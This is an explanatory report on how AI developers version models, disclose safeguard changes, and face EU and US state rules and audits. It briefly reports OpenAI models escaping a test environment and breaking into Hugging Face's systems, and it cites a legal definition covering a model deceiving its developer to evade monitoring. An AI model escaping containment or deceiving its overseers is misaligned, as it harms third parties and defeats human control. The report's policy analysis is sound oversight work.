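When a model starts refusing more requests, a tester can look for the reason in the developer's changelog, a dated public list of changes. How often this works depends on what developers publish. *Silent Updates*, an August 2026 preprint, is the most detailed survey of what they publish. It covers nine developers and seven hosts, which are companies that run other developers' models for customers.

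### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Abraham and Bucknall asked 29 questions about each of them.

| Subject | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version names | 4 | Can customers request an exact version that won't silently change? |
| Changelog | 5 | Does it mention changes to refusals, filters or content policy? |
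| Chatbot and API | 2 | Does the developer disclose which API version the chatbot uses? |
| Retirement of models | 6 | How many days' notice do customers get? |
| Safety evaluations | 7 | Can an outsider match the served model to a published evaluation? |
| Reproducibility | 3 | Can customers make the model repeat an answer? |
| Outside monitoring | 2 | Do the terms of service allow benchmarking? |

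One person scored all the developers, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but didn't score the developers independently. Others can repeat the check because the evidence file gives a source, an access date and the relevant passage for each of its more than 270 entries. The findings that no developer earned a particular point are fairly credible, because the researchers searched archived pages and technical documentation for counterexamples before accepting them.

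Developers scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere scored 22 points, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because the two chatbot questions didn't apply to it, which lowered its maximum to 35.

The totals are a poor guide to safeguards, and the answers to individual questions are more useful. A developer gets as much credit for a machine-readable changelog as for reporting safety changes in it. It could fail all three questions about tying a model to its evaluation and content policy and still score 34 of 37, or 92%.

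| What the developer publishes or permits | Developers |
|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of exact versions that customers can request | 5 of 9 |
| Benchmarking by third parties | 3 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
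| A list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to match a served answer to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most changelogs record new models and prices. Fewer than half of the developers use them to record changes in the behaviour of models already in use, but the preprint is inconsistent about the exact number. Its text gives four, the score next to the text gives three, and none of its tables lists the question.

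For seven of the nine developers, an outsider who sees refusals fall in March can't expect the changelog to show whether the company loosened a filter that month. The company may have announced such a change elsewhere, as Anthropic did with its August biology update. Even for the two developers that report safety changes, the survey can't show whether they report all of them, because no outsider has a complete list of changes to compare with the changelog.

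### Where the chain of custody breaks

A chain of custody is a checkable link from a published safety evaluation to the system users are served. Abraham and Bucknall looked for one in each developer's latest safety document. They counted a chain as complete if the document named a unique version, customers could still request that version, and the tests were described in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. They found no developer with a complete chain.

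GPT-5 is a good example because OpenAI documented it well. Its 40-page system card gives safety scores by category for several variants of the model. An outsider might want to know whether those scores apply to the GPT-5 that a business uses through the API.

1. The card gives scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. These are names of product variants that OpenAI can update, not of fixed snapshots.
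2. The API offers dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, so this is a reasonable guess at the version it tested, but the card doesn't confirm it.
3. If the guess is right, the business can request that snapshot. The outsider still has only OpenAI's word that the weights, system prompt and classifiers are the ones OpenAI tested.
4. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service. The outsider can't tell which revision applied during the tests, or whether the same one applies to the snapshot now.
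5. Repeating the tests would help, but OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its service for competing products, which could discourage some testers.

Step 3 matters most for safeguards. OpenAI could retrain a filter that sits in front of the snapshot without changing the snapshot's name or the system card. The published scores would then describe a system no longer in use, even if the new filter was better.

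Anthropic comes closest to a complete chain linking a model's name to its evaluation results. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its model names has referred to one fixed snapshot, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version. But some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate danger, but some of the results therefore don't describe the released model.

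Six of the nine developers repeat substantial safety evaluations for major releases, so the missing links aren't evidence that developers neglect testing. Only DeepSeek and Mistral scored no points on any of the seven evaluation questions.

### One name for many models

DeepSeek has offered the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024. A business writes the name into its software once, and DeepSeek later points that name to newer models. When DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek V2.5, for example, it kept the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder so that customers' software would continue to work, and upgraded the model behind both. The model behind deepseek-chat changed about every two months on average. A business that had tested deepseek-chat for safety could soon have been using a different model without changing its code.

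DeepSeek listed the new releases in public notes, so customers who read the notes knew that the model had changed. But the survey found no published safety results that would have let them compare the versions.

Product names can confuse both chatbot users and developers. *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that kept the old name. Anthropic published better benchmark results without explaining the improvement, and many developers began calling the new version Claude 3.6 to avoid confusion.

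Aliases also have a safety advantage, because customers who use one receive repairs to the model automatically, while those who request a fixed snapshot keep its faults. According to the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, OpenAI usually gives at least three months' notice before it removes a snapshot. It has also promised not to make changes "that impact the outputs" of snapshots. Taken literally, this would rule out even a stricter filter, but OpenAI probably meant only changes to the model itself. If so, a repair made through training could take months to reach snapshot customers, while a repaired filter could reach them at once.

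### Content hashes

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version it runs by a content hash computed from the deployed version. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so a researcher can publish a safety result with the hash, and someone else can request the same version months later.

Customers see only the hash that Replicate reports and would need the files to recompute it. Abraham and Bucknall therefore slightly overstate what the hash shows when they write that an evaluator can use it to verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. Replicate's practice is still good evidence that a working service can keep exact versions and give each a permanent identifier, so the lack of such identifiers elsewhere is mostly a choice.

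A developer such as OpenAI could publish a hash in its system card and return the current one with every answer. To reveal safeguard changes, the hash would have to cover the system prompt, filters and routing rules as well as the weights. Outsiders without the files would still have to trust the developer, or an auditor who could recompute the hash. But it would be an improvement, because a developer that changed a filter would have to report a new hash or make a false statement, whereas today it can leave the change unmentioned.

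The survey's four questions barely reflect differences in the strength of hosts' identifiers. Replicate scored three out of four, the same as five other hosts with weaker identifiers. Together AI was the only host to disclose the numerical precision at which it runs each model. For example, it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq offers the same weights without stating the precision.

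The company hosting a model can also affect which safeguards a customer gets. Microsoft's Azure service by default applies content filters that OpenAI's API doesn't have. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September. The results of a retest through one company's service may therefore not apply to customers of another.

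### Terms that restrict testing

The survey counts six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere forbids it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses against using their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that a company could apply these to benchmarking. They give the example of Anthropic, which cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025. News reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

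OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic, so its case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university researcher. Academics have published many tests of models from all five companies. "Six of nine" is therefore best read as a count of developers whose terms leave independent testers' legal position uncertain. That uncertainty could matter most to someone who repeatedly tests for failures that embarrass the company.

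Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking in good faith. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer within a set period.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A broader annual survey measures how open AI companies are about everything from training data to energy use. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria. The average fell to about 41 points from 58 in 2024. Part of this fall, which they describe as a decline in transparency, could reflect a harder test, because 55 of the criteria were new, only nine were unchanged, and the team had deliberately made some stricter. The drop in participation is better evidence of declining openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports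 that only 30% of the companies invited in 2025 agreed to submit a report about themselves, down from 74% the year before.

In the index, two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. At the same rate of disagreement, a second scorer would have disputed about 27 of the 257 applicable answers in *Silent Updates*, or three per developer. That could change the order of developers with similar totals, but probably not the main finding that evaluations aren't linked to the models being served.

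All 13 companies earned the index's point for a changelog. *Silent Updates* reports a much less favourable result, but the two are compatible because the index requires only a record of "new features, fixes, or performance improvements" for each version. The entries that earned Anthropic its point, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, are about new models and features, such as Claude Haiku 3.5's ability to analyse images. A company could earn the point without recording any change to a safeguard.

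On other criteria, the index found that six companies, including Meta and xAI, had no published system for naming and retiring versions. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked, and no company released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat such tests. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disclosed the numerical precision at which it serves its models.

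The two surveys can rank the same company very differently. AI21 scored 66 in the index, which put it in the top three, but came eighth of nine in *Silent Updates*. Anthropic did better than OpenAI in the index but worse in *Silent Updates*. A company that discloses a lot about how it built a model does not necessarily report later changes well.

Annual scores also give little information about delays. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments. A record of a safeguard repair is much less useful if it appears months later than if it appears the same day.

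### Archives of changed documents

Companies can edit their system cards and policies at any time, so outsiders need dated copies to see what has changed. Abraham and Bucknall used the Internet Archive to compare some pages with versions from one, three, six and twelve months earlier. Dedicated trackers can save copies more often.

ConductAtlas' *Version history* (2026) tracks changes to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. Between 9 July and 20 August 2026 it listed 11 changes, each with a description, a severity rating and a hash that identifies the saved copy. It rated all 11 as low severity. Ten mainly replaced links to other OpenAI articles, and one changed the formatting of the title. The number of alerts, about one every four days, therefore overstates how often OpenAI made substantive changes to its safety documentation. The tracker began on 6 July, so it missed an important change on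 24 April that added information about safeguards for the API.

A tracker is most useful when a company rewrites a claim or removes a promise without announcing it. It can routinely save passages like Anthropic's original description of the hidden limits on Fable 5, so readers don't have to rely on a blogger such as Willison to quote them before they change.

An archive of published documents can't reveal a change to a safeguard that the company never documents. Six weeks of trivial edits to the GPT-5.5 card therefore don't show whether OpenAI changed its filters during that time. Combining an archive with regular test prompts works better. If the model's refusals change sharply and neither the system card nor the changelog mentions it, the tester has found a possible silent update and can ask the developer about it.

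### Three triggers for disclosure

In place of vague terms such as "material" change, Abraham and Bucknall propose three specific triggers for disclosure, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark results or in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
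| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing rule, tool, tokenizer or computing budget | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

A company could realistically discover a new jailbreak in the evening, retrain its classifier overnight and deploy it the next morning, since Sangfor's repairs took 16 to 24 hours. The model's weights and name would stay the same.

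The capability trigger could easily miss this repair. If the fixed safety tests contain 2,000 harmful prompts, 20 of which use a similar jailbreak, a repair that reduces the successes among those 20 from 15 to 1 raises refusals on the whole set by only 0.7 percentage points. If the jailbreak is new, the fixed set may contain nothing like it, and the result may not change. Separate thresholds for each type of attack would help with the 20 similar prompts, but not with an attack missing from the tests.

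The drift trigger would probably miss it too, because a good repair barely affects ordinary requests. It could also miss a bad repair. If the new classifier wrongly blocked an extra 1% of ordinary prompts, the change would be below a 2% threshold, but a service with a million requests a day would wrongly block about 10,000 more of them daily.

The component trigger would apply because the company changed a classifier. It doesn't require calculating a threshold, and it would cover both loosening and tightening a filter. But logging a change doesn't show that it worked. For the log to be useful as evidence of remediation, a regulator would also have to require the date, the surfaces affected, the fault that prompted the change and the result of a retest.

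The number of changelog entries seems manageable. Sangfor dealt with 14 new threats between April and June 2026, which would mean about five entries a month. If a company also logged every small adjustment to a prompt or threshold, readers might miss the important entries among so many. It could avoid this by marking the changes that affect safeguards, as two of the nine developers do in their changelogs.

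### Objections to the triggers

Detailed notices could help attackers. If a company announces that it has fixed a particular role-play jailbreak in its chat application, attackers know what to try on its API and on other companies' models. As with researchers' reports, this risk is a good reason to delay the details, but a much weaker reason to conceal that a change took place. An attacker would learn very little from an entry such as "biology classifier retrained, 7 August, app and API".

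Wan and colleagues considered a similar objection when they asked companies how they prevent the theft of model weights. They concluded that a general description would weaken security little or not at all. Eight of the 13 companies provided one, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information. Preventing theft is a different problem from stopping jailbreaks, but the result suggests that companies can describe protections in general terms without much harm.

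Another weakness of fixed thresholds is that developers can tune their systems to the tests. Abraham and Bucknall accept that changing the tests or keeping them private would only reduce this problem. Developers could also split a large change into small ones that each stay below the threshold, unless a regulator measured drift from the last documented version instead of from the previous update.

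Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, because developers would bear higher compliance costs, face more scrutiny from auditors and lose some freedom to make quick changes. They note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have such rules. Companies in those industries usually change their products much less often than an AI developer adjusts its filters. Requiring developers to log a change after making it would suit overnight fixes better than requiring approval first, which could leave a known jailbreak working while the company waited.

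## What the law requires developers to record

Abraham and Bucknall propose a component trigger, which would require developers to log every change to a classifier. But the laws governments have passed mostly concern new models and serious harm, rather than changes like retraining a filter.

Suppose a large company has released one of the most capable general-purpose models in Europe and the United States. On a Monday in February 2027, a researcher reports a jailbreak that gets past the model's classifier for cyberattacks. The jailbreak has caused no known harm. The company retrains the classifier and deploys it that Wednesday. In May, after complaints about false positives, it retrains the classifier again to let more requests through. The model's weights and name stay the same throughout.

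Neither the European Union nor the three American states with laws on such models would clearly require the company to tell the public about either change. Their laws differ more in what the company must record and show to a regulator.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, because they could cause large-scale harm. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of these models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and document and report serious incidents.

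The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, although following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

The code covers the retrained classifier because it lists filters on inputs and outputs among its examples of safety mitigations. It also treats a model with different mitigations as a different version. The company must keep a detailed description of its mitigations up to date and give it to the AI Office on request, so it would have to revise the description in February and May. It must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

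The company must also keep track of its key decisions about systemic risk, though it may leave the records in different places until the AI Office asks for them. The code doesn't clearly require it to keep each outdated description. So in June, the company could have an accurate description of the current classifier but no description of the January version, which someone would need to judge the repair.

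### When the company must update its Model Report

Before release, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the company considers the systemic risks acceptable. The report must describe the mitigations, their limitations, and the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. The company must update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation "has been materially undermined". The code's examples include a serious incident, a near miss, and further training that materially changes the model's capabilities.

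In February, the jailbreak is more likely than the repair to require an update to the Model Report. If the report relied on a test in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, and the researcher has now found one, the company must reassess the risks and update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". It can release the repair before updating the report. If the jailbreak gives an attacker very little help, the company may not need to update the report.

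The May change is different because the company itself is choosing to weaken the filter. If the change materially undermines the explanation in the Model Report, the company must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before release. If the company believes the new classifier's only effect is to make fewer mistakes on harmless requests, it can release the classifier without either.

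This division is sensible because an urgent repair can go out at once, while a risky loosening of safeguards has to wait. But the company is the first to judge which kind of change it has made. To check that judgment, the AI Office would need the false-negative rates from before and after the update, and the code doesn't expressly require the company to measure them for every new classifier.

The company must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of approving it. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Each update includes a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. If the February jailbreak led to an update, the AI Office would have a dated document connecting the fault with the company's response.

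Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. One exception applies if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" haven't changed. It doesn't mention mitigations, so a company that had changed only its filters might claim it. The AI Office could object that the code lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under affordances and other sources of risk, but the wording is ambiguous.

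The AI Office sees the whole Model Report, except what national security law requires the company to redact. The public gets at most a summary, which the company has to publish only as far as is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Signatories must monitor their models after release to check whether the risks are still acceptable. The code suggests bug bounties, user feedback and reporting forms, but doesn't require any particular one. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment.

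A company may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow its disclosure procedure and meet some other conditions. The procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk. This limited delay is close to the embargo that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, and very different from the permanent secrecy they found in bounty programmes for weapons jailbreaks. But the code protects independent evaluators, so it may not protect an ordinary user who discovers a jailbreak.

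The jailbreak in the example caused no known harm, so the company wouldn't have to file an incident report. If criminals had used it in a serious cyberattack, the company would have had to file one within five days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

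The company would then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any mitigation that failed or that someone got around, and explain what the company did about it. The company must keep the documentation for at least five years.

This final report is the closest thing in European law to a full record of a repair. But the code counts an incident as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures, and doesn't expressly require a retest to show they work.

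The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office could therefore request the company's tests of the February repair and have experts try the jailbreak again. Confidentiality rules would limit what the public learned about the results.

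### High-risk systems

Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect whether the system still meets those requirements or alter its intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. Usama and Qadir note that changes that result from continued learning are exempt if the provider specified them in the first assessment.

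A classifier for cyberattacks doesn't by itself make the company's chatbot a high-risk system. But another business might use the same model to screen job applicants. If the February classifier began blocking security specialists' CVs because they mention penetration testing, the screening software would become less accurate. The software might then count as substantially modified because of a filter the business didn't change and wasn't told about.

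The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### "Substantially modified" in three American states

The first of the three state laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote that state's RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. The governor signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, it was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect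 on 1 January 2027.

All three laws apply to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address catastrophic risk, the risk that a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

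Under each law, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Illinois also requires these summaries in a machine-readable format.

None of the laws defines "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The company in the example would therefore check its own framework to see whether its change requires one.

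The wording of the laws suggests that a filter isn't part of the model. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including the computing power used for fine-tuning and other material modifications the developer makes to the model. Retraining a separate classifier doesn't modify the model in this sense. One could argue otherwise, because the laws define an AI model broadly, as a "machine-based system", and the published risk assessments depend on the filters. The first reading is more natural, so probably neither the February nor the May change would require a new transparency report by itself.

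This matters most in May. If the report summarised a risk assessment made when the classifier missed 5% of harmful requests, and the looser classifier misses 20%, readers would see an outdated assessment. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But it is unclear whether a developer breaks this rule by leaving up a statement that was true when published.

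The rule matters more when a company announces a repair. If the company claimed in February that the new classifier blocked 99% of attempts when its own tests showed 60%, the state could seek a penalty, provided the claim was about catastrophic risk. Outsiders still couldn't check the figure, but the company would have a legal reason not to invent it.

### Enforceable promises

The state laws also require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If the company promises in its framework to retest every retrained classifier against old jailbreaks, releasing the February repair without that test would break the law. This makes a voluntary procedure a legal duty, but only if the procedure is specific enough for someone to violate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set no fixed deadline for repairs in their frameworks, so a state would struggle to prove that one of them had been too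 slow.

The laws may encourage vague frameworks, because each additional promise is one a developer could violate. New York partly counters this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, including mitigations, while California and Illinois only require them to describe how they "approach" each one.

When a developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define this term either. Deleting a promise to retest classifiers would probably count as a material modification, so the public could learn about it within 30 days. Retraining a classifier doesn't modify the framework, so the public might never learn about it.

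None of the laws requires a general log of safeguard changes. If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the full text for five years. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits of compliance, and developers will have to keep each report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

New York may eventually require more. Its law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt additional reporting and publication requirements. Even without a new law, the office could probably require developers to record changes to classifiers.

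### What counts as an incident

The states define reportable incidents much more narrowly than the European code does. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
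- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A $10 million theft using the February jailbreak would be far below the $1 billion threshold. Even a much more damaging cyberattack might not qualify if people directed it, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The $10 million theft could well count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code.

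| | EU code of practice | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Record of a retrained classifier | Updated description of mitigations | Not expressly required | Not expressly required | Not expressly required |
| New assessment or report | If the case for acceptable risk is materially undermined | If the model is "substantially modified" | Same as California | Same as California |
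| First report of an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | AI Office and national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

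All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but reduced them to bring its law closer to California's.

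### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have already dealt with a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before sale, and a significant change to a device normally needs another submission. That is impractical for AI software that the maker expects to retrain often. The FDA therefore allows a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. In its 2024 guidance for AI devices, the agency describes three parts:

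1. The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. It sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way it will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

Suppose a maker sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. The maker's plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still detects at least 90% of strokes and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy patients. If a new version passes, the maker can release it without another submission but must document the change. The plan doesn't cover a version that fails. Changing the software to detect tumours would require a new submission regardless of the test results.

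A similar plan could cover the February repair. It might allow the company to retrain its cyberattack classifier on newly reported jailbreaks if none of 299 varied attempts at the reported attack succeeded, no earlier jailbreak worked again, and the false positive rate stayed within a set limit. The company would record the test results and the dates of the report, the release and the retest. It would also need evidence that the update hadn't changed decisions elsewhere. Usama and Qadir observe that both the FDA's plans and the AI Act's exemption presuppose this.

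But the stroke software's maker can choose its test images years in advance because strokes, unlike attackers' methods, don't change to avoid detection. Nobody can write test prompts for a jailbreak that doesn't exist yet, so a plan for safeguards would have to specify how to make the test instead of what is in it. For example, it could require people who didn't work on the repair to write the variants.

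Some attacks will also need a repair the plan didn't anticipate. For example, a plan that allowed only retraining wouldn't have covered Anthropic's switch to a single classifier for both questions and answers. A reasonable exception would let the developer tighten a safeguard immediately and submit the tests within a few days, but still require advance approval for any loosening outside the plan.

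Also, no agency approves such plans for general-purpose models. The EU and the three states receive or require documents about these models, but they don't authorise each model before release, as the FDA does with many devices. The nearest equivalent is in the European Model Report, where companies outline the new or materially updated mitigations they intend to use for versions they develop over the next six months. The AI Office could compare this outline with what a company later does, but the code doesn't require a pass mark for each planned change.

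### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of December 2026, there appear to have been no public penalties under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

California has taken OpenAI to court, but mainly under older, more general laws. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. This fits the law's definitions, which count losing control of a model as an incident only if someone dies or is injured.

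California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

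The suit is about safeguards during testing, so it may not establish what a company must do when it changes a filter on a released model. Closer to that question are the suits that at least eight states had already filed against OpenAI over ChatGPT's answers to users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. If these cases continue, the states may be able to obtain internal records showing when OpenAI learned of a fault and what it changed.

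Bonta also claims that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company hasn't been transparent. A subpoena can help establish the extent, but only if the company kept the relevant records. SB 53 doesn't expressly require a developer to record when or why it retrained a classifier.

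## Audits with access to internal records

A court can order a developer to hand over its records, but an auditor can examine them without a lawsuit if the developer cooperates. An audit is a systematic check of a company's claims and practices by someone who isn't responsible for the work under review. The auditor may be an employee who reports to the board or someone from outside the company.

### What an auditor can examine

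*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the information an auditor could use into four kinds. Structural information includes safety policies and organisation charts, and procedural information includes internal reports and descriptions of controls. Operational information includes incident records, staff interviews and internal test results. Technical information includes logs, code and monitoring systems. Developers already publish much of the structural information in their safety frameworks, but most evidence about a particular repair is operational or technical.

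| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | What outsiders usually have |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reports | Every fault that someone reported, including those the company rejected | The reports that a researcher or the company published |
| Severity decisions | Who rated a fault, on what evidence, and whether anyone later changed the rating | At most the final rating |
| Configuration history | The filters, prompts and thresholds in force on a given day | A model name and perhaps a changelog entry |
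| Test results | Both error rates before and after a change, on the same prompts | A few percentages that the company selected |
| Exceptions | Which accounts or releases skipped a safeguard or a test, and who allowed it | Usually nothing |

Exceptions to safeguards are easy to forget. Suppose a company switches off its biology filter for a university laboratory's three-month project, and nobody switches it back on for the laboratory after the project ends. A researcher who retests the filter from an ordinary account will find it working. An auditor with the list of exceptions can see that this one should have ended.

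The 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax is an example of why policies aren't enough. According to Gomez and colleagues, investigators found that Equifax had a documented risk register and policies for handling incidents, but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

### Tracing faults to repairs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer repaired the faults that people reported over six months. The audit could have five steps.

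1. **Obtain the full list of reports.** Reports arrive by many routes. Anthropic, for example, has a disclosure form, bug bounties, an email address for jailbreaks, informal contacts with researchers and three channels for its own staff. The auditor combines the records from every route, then asks outside researchers what they submitted and checks that those reports are on the list. The auditor could also have someone submit a few test reports from ordinary accounts.
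2. **Draw a random sample.** If the company chose the cases, it could choose its best repairs. The sample should include reports that the company rejected, since a wrongly rejected report is a fault that nobody is fixing.
3. **Match each report to a decision and a deployed change.** The auditor looks for the severity rating, the person who approved the response, and the date on which the change reached users. If the company decided not to act, there should be a reason on file.
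4. **Rerun the archived fault on the old and current versions.** The old version is the one in service when the report arrived. The auditor uses the original attack as well as variants that the repair team hasn't seen.
5. **Confirm that the tested configuration is the one served.** The auditor reads the configuration from the company's live servers on randomly chosen days, for both the app and the API, and compares its content hash with that of the tested version.

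Random sampling is good at finding widespread failures but often misses rare ones. If the list has 200 reports and the company never properly repaired 20 of them, a sample of 30 has only about a 3% chance of missing all 20. If only two faults remain unrepaired, the chance of missing both is 72%. The auditor should therefore examine every report of a severe fault and sample only the rest.

Auditors need to test the old version because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as a mistake in the archived prompt.

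| Attack on the old version | Attack on the current version | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | The system now stops this attack |
| Works | Works | The repair failed or never reached this version |
| Fails | Fails | Nothing about the repair, because the auditor hasn't reproduced the fault |
| Fails | Works | The archived setup is wrong, or a later change made the system weaker |

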